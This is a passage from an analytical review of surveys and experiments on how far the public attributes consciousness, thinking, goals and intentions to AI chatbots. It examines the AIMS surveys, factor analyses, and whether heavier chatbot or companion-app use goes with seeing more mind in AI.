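Both readings so far rest on the assumption that people's answers express what they think. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the philosopher Peters (2026) questions this. He lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious, ordered roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

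| Attitude | What the speaker is doing | Believes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Suggesting it for gain, while ready to take it back | No |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems to be expected | No |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing loyalty to a group, such as the fans of a companion app | No |
| Imaginative affirmation | Treating it as true in imagination, as with a cartoon character | No |
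| Acceptance | Using it as a working assumption, for example out of caution | No |
| In-between belief | Sincerely claiming to believe it, while automatic reactions suggest otherwise | Partly |
| Unbiased belief | Believing it on the evidence available and staying open to correction | Yes |
| Biased belief | Believing it partly because of wishes or bias, and explaining away evidence against it | Yes |
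| Non-bizarre delusion | Clinging to it against overwhelming evidence, at a cost to everyday life | Yes |
| Bizarre delusion | Building it into fantastical ideas, such as that the chatbot is a god | Yes |

Peters's example of strategic pretence is the company behind Replika, which markets its chatbot as an "empathetic friend" but states on a help page that it is not sentient. His example of allegiance comes from political psychology. Some American conservatives told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist, and researchers have interpreted this as a way for those conservatives to show support for their own side, since people who really believed it would surely have been more alarmed.

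Conformity is the most plausible reason that people in an anonymous online survey would rate chatbots as somewhat conscious without believing it. Journalists and companies routinely write that chatbots "think" and "understand", so a respondent with no opinion may assume that a modest rating is the sensible answer. Imagination could also matter, particularly for people who use companion apps and are used to playing along. Strategic pretence seems unlikely, because respondents would need a reason to deceive whoever reads the results, and few of the 300 ordinary Americans surveyed in 2023 probably felt much loyalty to a movement for chatbot consciousness.

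Peters's analysis is conceptual, and he has no data on how common each attitude is. He also says the surveys found that a majority of people "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", which overstates what most of them did. Someone who marks 16 out of 100 has hardly made the claim that his ten attitudes are supposed to explain. His distinction applies more naturally to the 10% who said yes about ChatGPT. If some of them were conforming or playing along, the share of real believers is below 10%.

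The mismatch can also go in the other direction. A person who half suspects that ChatGPT has feelings may answer "no" because "yes" sounds foolish. Peters allows for this when he describes users who sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious but feel guilty after insulting one. Surveys that rely on self-reports will miss mismatches in both directions.

Researchers could look for belief that chatbots are conscious in other ways. Peters suggests tests of automatic associations, which measure how quickly people connect chatbots with words such as "aware". Caviola proposes checking whether people would make real sacrifices to relieve an AI's apparent pain. But such sacrifices may not reflect a belief that the AI feels anything. In the game with GPT-4, participants gave up money for reasons that had nothing to do with the model's feelings.

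### What "not sure" leaves open

Those who read the surveys the other way can reply that the sceptics count doubt as denial. In the 2024 representative sample, 45% said that no existing AI was sentient, so the other 55% either thought that one was or were unsure. Such doubt is itself notable, since presumably few people would be unsure whether a toaster was sentient. Some of the 38% who were unsure may only have meant that they didn't know what laboratories had built, but that explanation works less well for the 37% who were unsure about ChatGPT, which anyone could try.

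Whether the share of believers seems small also depends on what one expected. Pauketat and colleagues recorded their predictions before the first AIMS survey in 2021, and people attributed more mind to AI than the researchers had predicted. The share who answered yes, one adult in six, is well short of a majority but larger than one would expect if hardly anyone believed in sentient AI.

People take precautions against many things they think unlikely, so admitting even a small chance that a chatbot is conscious can affect how they act. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, and three quarters of respondents wanted 40% or more. Three quarters also put the chance that any such AI existed in 2024 at 25% or less. For most people, then,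 the possibility falls well short of what they would require, which supports Caviola's view that it carries little moral weight. It might still make someone uneasy about insulting a chatbot, or more willing to believe one that claims to be in pain.

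## Understanding, goals and intentions: what people attribute besides consciousness

Survey respondents rate AI much higher on thinking than on feeling, but their ratings for goals and intentions are hard to interpret.

### Thinking and feeling

In the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, people rated how far current AIs have four capacities, using a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). In the 2023 supplement, a separate sample rated LLMs on the same four. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, give the averages:

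| Capacity | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | LLMs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

Analytic thinking scored 26 to 31 points higher than feelings each time. The researchers had expected a wider gap. Their predictions for 2021 were about right for thinking and rationality but too low for feelings and emotions.

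All four ratings of AI in general rose between 2021 and 2023, and Anthis and colleagues report each rise as statistically significant. A simple comparison with the published standard errors, which indicate how much an average varies by chance between samples, gives reason for some caution. The rise in analytic thinking is about four times its standard error, but the other three are only about twice theirs, which is close to the usual borderline for significance.

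LLMs scored lower than AI in general, even though ChatGPT was the most talked-about AI in the world that year. The definitions probably contributed. The survey defined "robots/AIs" as including virtual copies of human brains, but described LLMs as algorithms that recognize, summarize and generate text. The supplement also had more questions about risk. People may also have had something other than a chatbot in mind when they rated AI in general. Even in February 2026, only 29% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) named chatbots as the first technology that "AI" brings to mind, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

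Two later American studies found a wider gap between the thinking and the feeling that people attribute to LLMs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 adults with no specialist knowledge of AI rated LLMs on 40 capacities in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 7, cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first two averages would be 60 and about 13. A few months earlier, participants in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* had given ChatGPT averages of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

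The surveys' averages for thinking are therefore close, at just under 60 out of 100, but the AIMS average for feelings is more than twice as high as the other two. Careless answers could explain part of this gap. People who move a slider at random average about 50, which would raise a low average a lot but hardly change one near 60. But random answers alone could raise an average from 12 to 32 only if more than half the respondents gave them. The choice of panel probably matters too, since both later studies recruited through Prolific, whose participants are also less likely to say that sentient AI exists.

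People rate AIs highly for thinking, but not for everything on the agency side of mind. Ladak and colleagues found that people placed AIs between inanimate objects and ants for agency. Few people would consider an ant more intelligent than ChatGPT, so participants presumably had in mind something like acting for oneself, as an ant does, rather than waiting for a prompt like a chatbot.

### Goals, values and power

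The 2023 supplement also asked to what extent "current large language models (i.e., those that exist in 2023, like ChatGPT)" have ten other capacities. The researchers based the wording on a 2022 paper by Ngo and colleagues about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Several items therefore describe capacities that worry safety researchers.

| Capacity | Average rating of LLMs (0–100) |
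|---|---|
| Being friendly with humans | 51.4 |
| Situational awareness | 46.3 |
| Maintaining human-safe goals | 45.7 |
| Controlling themselves | 45.0 |
| Seeking power | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| Upholding human values | 42.2 |
| Understanding human values | 41.7 |
| Deciding their own goals | 41.6 |
| Self-awareness | 41.1 |

Anthis and colleagues conclude that people more readily attribute cooperation to LLMs than self-awareness, independent goals or an understanding of human values, but the ratings support this only weakly. Although friendliness stands out, the other nine averages are within about five points of one another, and seeking power ranks above both upholding and understanding human values.

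Ratings for "having their own motivations" averaged 42.8, but the answers were spread across the whole scale. The standard errors imply that individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average) of about 30 points, close to the 29 expected if every position on the slider had been equally popular. This means that the average can't be explained by nearly everyone choosing a number near the middle out of indecision. It also doesn't mean that 43% of people believe LLMs have motivations, because it averages ratings rather than counting believers.

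The reason for the spread is less clear. Some people may firmly believe that LLMs have motivations while others firmly deny it, or many may have had no opinion and picked a number somewhat arbitrarily. A slider has no position for "not sure", an answer that 37% of the same respondents chose when asked whether ChatGPT was sentient. If that 37% had also been unsure about motivations and had all marked 50, the other respondents would have needed to average about 39 to produce the published average.

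Few of the people who produce such an average may be believers, as the answers about feeling show. Respondents gave LLMs an average of 31.9 for having feelings, but only 10% of the same respondents said that ChatGPT was sentient. The supplement had no yes-or-no question about goals, so the share who would say outright that LLMs have goals is unknown and could be well under 40%.

The main AIMS survey covered intentions differently, in one of four questions from an established anthropomorphism scale that runs from 0 to 10. In 2023, the mean rating was 4.04 for whether the average AI has intentions, 3.71 for whether the average computer has a mind of its own, 3.23 for whether the average robot has consciousness, and 3.22 for whether the average digital simulation has emotions. Intentions scored highest, but each question was about a different machine. People may have found intentions more plausible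 than emotions, or "AI" may have sounded more capable than "digital simulation".

None of these four averages changed significantly between 2021 and 2023, but they may have risen as the slider ratings did. A rise as large as the one for feelings would have added less than 0.3 points on this shorter scale, which could easily go undetected in a survey of this size. The lack of a significant change still suggests that ChatGPT's release did not convince large numbers of people that AI has intentions.

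### Which capacities go together

Pauketat and colleagues applied factor analysis to the fourteen ratings of LLMs to find out how people differ in their opinions of a single kind of machine. They were looking for ratings that rose and fell together across respondents, whereas Gray and colleagues had looked for capacities that did so across characters. If people who rate LLMs highly for seeking power also tend to rate them highly for having motivations, whatever they say about rationality, the method treats the two ratings as signs of one underlying opinion, or factor. A capacity's loading shows how closely it is related to a factor.

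The researchers tried one, two and three factors, and checked how well each version reproduced the pattern in the data. On a common measure of misfit, where 0.08 or less counts as good, one factor scored 0.174, two scored 0.117 and three scored 0.060. So a simple division into thinking and feeling did not describe these opinions well. Goals and power needed a factor of their own:

| Group | Capacities | Average rating | Variation explained |
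|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and relational | Being rational, thinking analytically, being friendly, maintaining human-safe goals, upholding human values, understanding human values, situational awareness, controlling themselves | 47 | 39% |
| Self-direction | Seeking power, having their own motivations, deciding their own goals | 43 | 22% |
| Feeling | Having feelings, experiencing emotions | 32 | 12% |

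(The average ratings are simple means of the figures given earlier. They leave out self-awareness, which loaded almost equally on the cognitive and self-direction factors, at 0.39 and 0.38.)

Understanding human values loaded at 0.72 on the cognitive and relational factor and at zero on self-direction. People who say an LLM understands what humans care about therefore seem to mean something close to saying it is rational and well behaved. Friendliness also went with analytic thinking much more than with feelings, which suggests that people see a chatbot's warmth as a skill rather than a sign of affection.

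Pauketat and colleagues infer from the 39% that people may see digital minds as more cognitive and relational than emotional. The average ratings support this, but the percentages are poor evidence, because a factor usually explains more of the variation when more of the questions concern it. Eight of the fourteen capacities clearly belong to the cognitive and relational group, and only two concern feeling. If the questionnaire had covered ten emotions and two thinking skills, the percentages would probably have been reversed, even with the same views of LLMs.

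The same imbalance affects the index of LLM mind attribution. A high score mostly reflects a belief that LLMs are rational, friendly and safe, so it is not very surprising that people with high scores also saw AI as less threatening. The groups may also partly reflect approval of AI. Most of the cognitive and relational items are compliments, while "seeking power" is closer to an accusation, so people who like AI might agree only with the compliments, without having any particular theory about its mind.

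Chen and colleagues also found three groups among their 40 capacities, but intentions were grouped differently. Reasoning, knowing, remembering and doing computations formed the cognitive group. Having intentions, holding beliefs, having free will, being self-aware and having thoughts went with the emotions, in the group that averaged only 1.75 out of 7. In Gray and colleagues' study, thought was part of agency. People seem to accept that LLMs process information, but mostly don't accept that they have thoughts and want things.

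In both analyses, the ratings for having aims are distinct from the ratings for being clever. The analyses disagree about whether aims are also distinct from feelings, but the result depends partly on which other items are in the list. If the list includes many bodily and emotional capacities, intentions and emotions may seem alike to respondents simply because both suggest an inner life. The analyses disagree more seriously about how strongly people attribute aims. The AIMS respondents rated self-direction closer to thinking than to feeling, but Chen and colleagues' respondents rated the group containing intentions near the bottom of the scale. It is hard to say whether the American public thinks chatbots have aims until someone asks both kinds of sample the same questions.

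Chen and colleagues also showed that these opinions can shift quickly. They randomly assigned people to watch no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. The first presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, the second as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with agency and intentions. The companion video raised cognitive ratings to 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional ratings to 2.15, against 1.62. The overall effect remained when they excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. They replicated the effect in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

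The machine video did not reduce the ratings compared with no video. The emotional ratings were already low, but the cognitive ones could have fallen a lot. Hearing how an LLM works apparently doesn't stop people from thinking it reasons and knows things.

### Attributed intelligence and taking advice

Whether people attribute intelligence or feeling to a chatbot also matters for how they treat its advice. In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's population quiz, each participant answered 40 questions and could switch to ChatGPT's supposed answer each time. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers.

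The advice contradicted the first answer in 39% of cases, and participants switched to the advised answer in 58% of those cases. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often. Among people who attributed almost no experience to it, each extra point on the 100-point intelligence scale went with about 0.3 percentage points more switching, or about 12 percentage points between ratings of 40 and 80.

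By contrast, people who thought ChatGPT more capable of experiencing states such as fear, hope and guilt switched less often. The evidence for this is weaker. The result was only just significant in a conventional test (p = 0.042), although a Bayesian analysis, which compared how well statistical models with and without attributed experience explained the data, clearly favoured including it. The researchers had planned for 200 participants and recruited more when the early results for consciousness were inconclusive. Extending a study in this way makes conventional tests less reliable, so they reported both analyses.

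Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. The effects of attributing intelligence and experience may therefore cancel out, which would also explain why people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not take its advice more often. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that people who had watched the companion video attributed the most mind to LLMs but trusted their output less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

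The advice experiment does not show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT causes people to follow its advice, because people who already rely on ChatGPT may conclude that it is intelligent. The quiz does not seem to have affected the ratings much, since people who took it before rating ChatGPT's intelligence gave almost the same average as those who took it after (60 against 58). The result may also apply only to factual questions. Someone asking for advice about a divorce might prefer a chatbot that seems to know what grief is like.

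### Whether chatbots understand

Researchers have asked about different kinds of understanding. The AIMS supplement asked about understanding human values, and one of Chen and colleagues' items was "understanding how others are feeling". Philosophers debate a somewhat different question, which is whether an LLM grasps the meaning of the words it produces. Surveys that ask the public this directly are hard to find.

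The closest is a poll of 500 American LLM users from January 2025, which Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, describes as one of the first based on a probability sample (one in which chance, not volunteering, decides who is invited). It asked users whether the LLM they used most "acts like it" does various things:

| The LLM acts like it... | Much of the time | Some of the time | A small amount of the time | Not at all | Don't know |
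|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands you | 13% | 27% | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| Shows the capacity to think and reason | 14% | 25% | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| Makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 7% | 18% | 17% | 33% | 24% |

Between 13% and 70% of users feel that their LLM acts as if it understands them, depending on which answers are counted. The 70% figure includes everyone who gave more than the minimum answer, as does the largest figure for ChatGPT's consciousness. The report's summary uses an intermediate figure of 40%.

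Even the 13% do not necessarily believe that an LLM understands them. A user who thinks of an LLM as a clever imitation could truthfully say that it acts as if it understands. Some may also have meant only that it usually interprets their requests correctly, as people might say of a voice-controlled satnav. The question measures how users experience an LLM's behaviour, and their views about what produces it may be quite different.

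In the same poll, 49% of users said that the LLMs they use are smarter than they are, including 26% who said "a lot smarter". Only 14% said that their main LLM acts like it can think and reason much of the time. This suggests that some users consider an LLM very smart without seeing much thinking in it, perhaps in the way that a calculator is better at arithmetic than its owner.

Rainie also asked roughly half of the users whether LLMs would develop "their own identity and goals" over the next decade. Of these, 40% called it likely, including 11% who called it very likely, and 42% called it unlikely, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. People who expect LLMs to develop goals presumably think they have few or none now, so the 40% figure does not show how many users think today's chatbots have goals.

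## Does heavier use lead people to attribute more mind?

In several surveys, people who use AI more often also see more mind in it. In Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 survey of 300 Americans, people who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it as more conscious. Colombatto told Imprint that the two had expected the opposite, because they thought frequent users would come to see ChatGPT as a tool. If use causes the higher ratings, more people should see a mind in chatbots as the technology spreads. But heavy users may have already differed from other people before they started using ChatGPT.

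### How closely use and attribution go together

Live Science reports that respondents in the 2023 survey rated ChatGPT and said how often they used it in the same sitting. The result therefore shows that use and ratings are correlated, but not which came first. Kang and colleagues found a similar link in a survey of 123 South Koreans.

Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in October and November 2024 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far AI can "plan and do things on purpose" and how far it can feel emotions, sensations and drives. The averages were 4.6 for planning and 2.7 for feeling, and at least half of the participants rated feeling at 1 or lower. Those who used AI more tended to give higher ratings for both planning (a correlation of 0.19) and feeling (0.26).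 Both links are modest, with differences in use accounting for about 4% of the variation in planning ratings and 7% in feeling ratings.

The measure of adolescents' use also covered much more than chatbots. Its seven questions included how often they unlocked a phone or computer with their face, voice or fingerprint, so an adolescent who had never used ChatGPT could still score fairly high.

The Polish survey gives indirect and conflicting evidence. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that younger and more educated people are more likely to use ChatGPT. If use went with attributing more mind, we would expect both groups to be less sceptical that ChatGPT is conscious. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* found the expected pattern for age, with older Poles slightly more sceptical, but more educated Poles were also more sceptical.

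A more direct challenge comes from the 2024 experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. The researchers asked 410 Americans how often they used three kinds of AI product, with eight possible answers from "I've never used these" to "More than once a day". They then estimated how much the consciousness rating for ChatGPT, on the 1–100 scale, changed with each step up in the use of one product while use of the other two stayed the same:

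| Product | Median use | Change in consciousness rating per step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital assistants, such as Siri and Alexa | About once a day | −0.02 | −1.27 to 1.24 |
| Chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude | About once a week | 0.30 | −1.01 to 1.60 |
| Social AI, such as Replika and Character AI | Never | 4.50 | 3.24 to 5.76 |

If the relation is a straight line, someone who uses chatbots more than once a day would rate ChatGPT only about 2 points higher than someone who never uses them. For social AI, the same comparison gives a difference of more than 30 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the evidence for a link with social AI was very strong. A Bayesian analysis favoured leaving chatbot use out of the model.

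The two American results may be compatible. People who often talked to ChatGPT in 2023 may also have been more likely to use companion apps, which could explain part of the earlier link. Frequent users in 2023 were also early adopters, who may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. By the following summer, more of the frequent users may have been people whose employers had told them to try it.

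### Three explanations for the link

Talking with a chatbot could lead people to attribute more mind to it, because each exchange gives them another chance to notice something that seems human. Or people who already suspect that ChatGPT understands them might use it more, since they have more reason to confide in it. Colombatto told Imprint that her survey could not distinguish between these two possibilities. Some personal trait might also lead people both to use AI and to see minds in it.

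A general tendency to anthropomorphize may lead people both to use AI more and to attribute more mind to it. Pan and colleagues measured this tendency with a standard fifteen-item questionnaire, which includes questions such as "To what extent does the wind have intentions?" Adolescents who scored higher used AI more (a correlation of 0.27) and attributed more planning (0.49) and especially more feeling (0.67) to it.

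If the trait were the only connection between use and attribution, their correlation should equal the product of the trait's correlations with each. For feeling, the product is 0.27 × 0.67, or 0.18, compared with the observed 0.26. For planning, it is 0.13, compared with 0.19. By this rough estimate, the trait could account for about 70% of the correlation in both cases, leaving a small remainder for the other explanations.

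Pan and colleagues tested a slightly different outcome, the gap between the adolescents' ratings of humans and of AI. The gap was smaller among heavier AI users, almost entirely because they rated AI higher. After the researchers controlled for anthropomorphic tendency, AI use did not help predict the size of the gap.

They present this as a possible chain in which use strengthens the tendency to anthropomorphize, which then narrows the gap. But the data would fit equally well if the tendency came first and drove both use and attribution. Either way, use and attribution would be unrelated among people with the same level of the tendency, which is all that a survey at a single moment can check. The tendency also isn't completely fixed, so experience could change it. When earlier researchers gave adults the questionnaire twice, 12 to 19 weeks apart, the two scores correlated at only 0.55.

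The questionnaire also partly measures what it is supposed to explain. Its items cover machines as well as wind and animals, including whether the average robot has consciousness. An adolescent who thinks machines have minds will therefore score higher on both the "trait" and attribution to AI, so the 70% is probably an overestimate.

### Experiments that control what people see

Experiments can rule out some of these explanations by controlling who is exposed to a chatbot. The psychologists Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone have run several. In an early one, from 2023, participants attributed more mind to ChatGPT after reading three of its answers than they had before, as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming note.

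The same people gave both ratings, so pre-existing differences between heavy and light users can't explain this rise. But participants who answer the same questions before and after an impressive demonstration may guess what the researchers hope to see. The rise may also partly reflect a change in how people use the scale. In a separate paper, *Large language models have divergent effects*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found that exposure to LLMs made people rate their own minds more highly too. If reading a chatbot's answers raises people's ratings of minds in general, not all of the increase for ChatGPT reflects a new belief about ChatGPT.

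The team extended this work with four experiments in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026). One of the researchers summarises them in QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's responses, and others chatted with one themselves. The systems included ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA models. Afterwards, people attributed more agency to the chatbots and, in some of the experiments, more experience.

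Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. Many of the people who chatted asked plain factual questions, so they saw little of the humour or creativity in the examples the researchers had picked. This fits the Korean finding that displays of knowledge made a chatbot seem less conscious to many readers. It also suggests that how much mind people attribute to a chatbot depends on what they use it for as well as how much they use it.

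Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's experiment provides another test, because the researchers randomly chose who would take its population quiz before rating ChatGPT. Those people had already seen 40 answers, supposedly from ChatGPT, and they rated it as slightly more conscious than the others did. This difference was just significant in a conventional test (p = 0.045), but a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no difference. They also rated its experience a little higher (13.6 against 10.9), but that could easily be chance. Each answer was only the name of a country, so if the content of the text matters, one would expect a weak effect.

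All these exposures lasted minutes. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* reports a longer experiment, in which 52 people spent several days talking to a chatbot as they would to a friend. The researchers compared the participants' answers after the conversations with their answers after a period of keeping a journal.

| Rating of AI chatbots | After friendly conversation | After journaling | p-value |
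|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy (how alive and lifelike they seem) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.019 |
| Anthropomorphism (how humanlike they seem) | 3.20 | 2.98 | 0.078 |

Only the rise in animacy was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that participants did not come to see chatbots as more humanlike. But the two increases were nearly the same size, and the Bayesian evidence was weak both for an effect on animacy and against one on anthropomorphism. The experiment had too few participants to show that conversation affects one impression but not the other. People can also find a chatbot lifelike without believing that it has feelings or goals.

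The experiments are good evidence that exposure can lead people to attribute more mind, at least briefly. But they are limited as an explanation of the survey results, because they compare people before and after a small amount of exposure, while the surveys compare light users with heavy ones. Someone who has never seen ChatGPT write a poem may revise their opinion sharply the first time and hardly at all the hundredth time. In that case, the experiments would find an effect even if daily users saw no more mind in ChatGPT than weekly users did.

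### What people hear about chatbots

Heavy users of AI probably also watch more videos and read more articles about it, and this could affect their opinions separately from use. The video experiment with 470 participants helps here, because nobody in it had to use an LLM. An earlier report of it, by Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, gives the average rating across all 40 mental capacities, on the scale from 1 to 7:

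| Video | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2.89 |
| LLMs as machines that predict the next word | 2.80 |
| LLMs as tools | 2.90 |
| LLMs as companions | 3.37 |

The companion video raised attribution by about half a point, equivalent to 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Its narrator explicitly compared talking to an LLM with "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". Ratings of the five capacities that the video mentioned rose by about a point compared with no video, and ratings of the other 35 rose by 0.4.

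Most of these participants had little experience of their own to compare with the video. Nearly half had used ChatGPT a few times but not regularly, and most had never used or never heard of the other products on the list. A five-minute video might have less effect on someone who uses an LLM every day.

Milder differences in wording may have no effect. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster, reports that 529 people read news stories about LLMs, some describing the systems in human terms and others using computational metaphors. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities that people attributed to LLMs. The companion video may have had an effect when these stories did not because it invited viewers to imagine a relationship with a chatbot, whereas news stories usually describe one from outside.

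### Why a more experienced sample attributed less mind

The AIMS survey of late 2024 seems to contradict the link between use and attribution. Its two samples, one from Ipsos and other panels and the other from Prolific, differed greatly in their experience of AI. Pauketat and colleagues found that the more experienced sample attributed less mind:

| Measure | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
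| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Average mind attribution (0–100) | 45.61 | 40.62 |
| Say that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Say that it does not | 45% | 64% |
| Say that sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

Yet when the researchers compared individuals, people with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more mind to it. A simplified, invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that two panels contain light and heavy users of AI:

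| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Light users' average rating | 44 | 38 |
| Heavy users' average rating | 49 | 43 |
| Share who are heavy users | 30% | 60% |
| Average rating for the whole panel | 45.5 | 41 |

In both panels, heavy users give ratings 5 points higher than light users. Panel B has twice as many heavy users, but its average is still lower because something else about its members lowers all their ratings by 6 points. If 30% of Panel B were heavy users, its average would fall to 39.5 and the gap between the panels would widen.

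Pauketat and her co-authors did a similar calculation with the real data. The Prolific respondents scored 5 points lower on mind attribution than the other sample. The researchers estimated how attribution varied with exposure across individuals and multiplied this by the difference in average exposure between the samples. By this estimate, the Prolific respondents' greater exposure should have put them about 1.4 points above the other sample (−27.6% of the gap). All the measured differences together, including age, income and politics, should have put them about 2.2 points above. Factors that the survey didn't measure must therefore have lowered their ratings by about 7 points relative to the other sample.

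The researchers don't know what these factors are. Careless answers in the Ipsos sample could have pulled its average towards the middle of the slider, but if the two samples otherwise agreed, more than half of the Ipsos respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the whole gap. Prolific members may also be more sceptical by temperament, or have thought more about AI because academics often ask them about it. Consistent with this, fewer of them were unsure whether sentient AI exists, and more thought it possible in principle. They seem to have decided that today's machines lack minds without ruling out that future ones could have them.

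The comparison between the samples is therefore poor evidence that use reduces attribution. The positive relation across individuals is not very good evidence that use increases it either, because the survey's exposure questions didn't measure use alone. One asked how often people read or watched material about robots and AI, including films and comics, so a science-fiction fan could score highly without ever having used a chatbot. Another asked how often they interacted with responsive AIs or robots that "can choose their own behavior". People who talk to ChatGPT all day could truthfully answer "never" if they see it as a mere program, or "daily" if they think it makes its own choices. To the extent that the exposure measure relies on this question, it correlates with mind attribution partly because it also measures mind attribution. The 64% and 29% refer to people who had *ever* had a conversation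 with a robot or AI, which could mean one exchange with a voice assistant.

### Companions and assistants

The kind of use may matter more than the amount, since using social AI predicted consciousness ratings in the 2024 experiment and using ordinary chatbots did not. Manoli and colleagues compared 101 heavy users of ChatGPT with 101 heavy users of Replika, both recruited through Prolific and social media. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month.

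Participants ranked sixteen possible roles for their chatbot. ChatGPT users mostly treated theirs as an assistant or tool, and Replika users mostly treated theirs as a friend. The two uses overlapped, with "advisor" near the top of both lists, but the groups differed sharply in the minds they saw:

| Measure | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind of their chatbot | 3.81 | 5.74 |
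| Sentience of their chatbot | 2.14 | 5.43 |
| Moral agency of their chatbot, such as a sense of right and wrong | 4.77 | 5.04 |
| Say that sentient AI already exists | 8.9% | 27.7% |
| Say that AI will never be sentient | 32.7% | 16.8% |

The differences in perceived mind and sentience were each more than one standard deviation, which is very large for this field. The difference in moral agency was not statistically significant, perhaps because a chatbot that explains why lying is wrong seems to have a sense of right and wrong whether people use it for work or for company.

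The ChatGPT column fits less well with the idea that heavy use leads people to see minds in AI. Manoli and colleagues asked whether any existing AI is sentient, using the same words as the AIMS survey, where 17% of the representative sample and 11% of the Prolific sample said yes. Among heavy ChatGPT users the figure was 8.9%, no higher than among the AIMS respondents, most of whom used AI less. The comparison is rough, because the group of 101 heavy users was younger than the general public and its margin of error is between five and six points. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that hours of ordinary ChatGPT use convince many people that AI is sentient.

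Replika users may have seen more mind in their chatbot because Replika encourages it. Users can name the chatbot, give it an avatar, make voice calls to it and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. It remembers earlier conversations and expresses affection, and in the Korean study emotional language was among the main features that made a chatbot seem conscious. Replika's marketing also resembles the companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

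But people choose to download Replika, and those who do differ in other ways. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, the Replika users were more prone to anthropomorphize in general and more inclined to believe that technology can contain a spirit. They also reported more depression, had less education and lower incomes, and knew less about AI.

The groups differed by half a standard deviation in anthropomorphic tendency. If this tendency were as closely related to attributing mind as it was among the adolescents in Pan and colleagues' study (0.67), it would produce a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in perceived mind. Manoli and colleagues found a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, so this trait alone probably can't explain the result. Several traits together might, and months with Replika could also have strengthened the tendency itself.

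Loneliness could contribute too. According to its summary, Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that loneliness predicted attributing more experience to LLMs, but not more agency, and that the effect depended on people's prior exposure to LLMs. Lonely people have a reason to seek out a companion app, and perhaps also to hope that it cares about them. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, Replika users were somewhat lonelier on average, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

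Participants' ratings of ChatGPT in the 2024 experiment were related to their use of Replika and similar apps, but not to their use of ChatGPT. Social AI users may carry over their feelings about a companion to other chatbots. Manoli and colleagues found signs of such spillover, since people's views of their own chatbot were related to their views of AI in general, even after controlling for general attitudes to technology. Alternatively, companion apps may attract people who would see a mind in any chatbot, including one they seldom use.

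Even people who have close relationships with chatbots often don't believe the chatbots are sentient. Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 30 of their participants and found that people could be deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Almost three quarters of the Replika users surveyed did not say that sentient AI already exists.

### Whether attribution has grown with use

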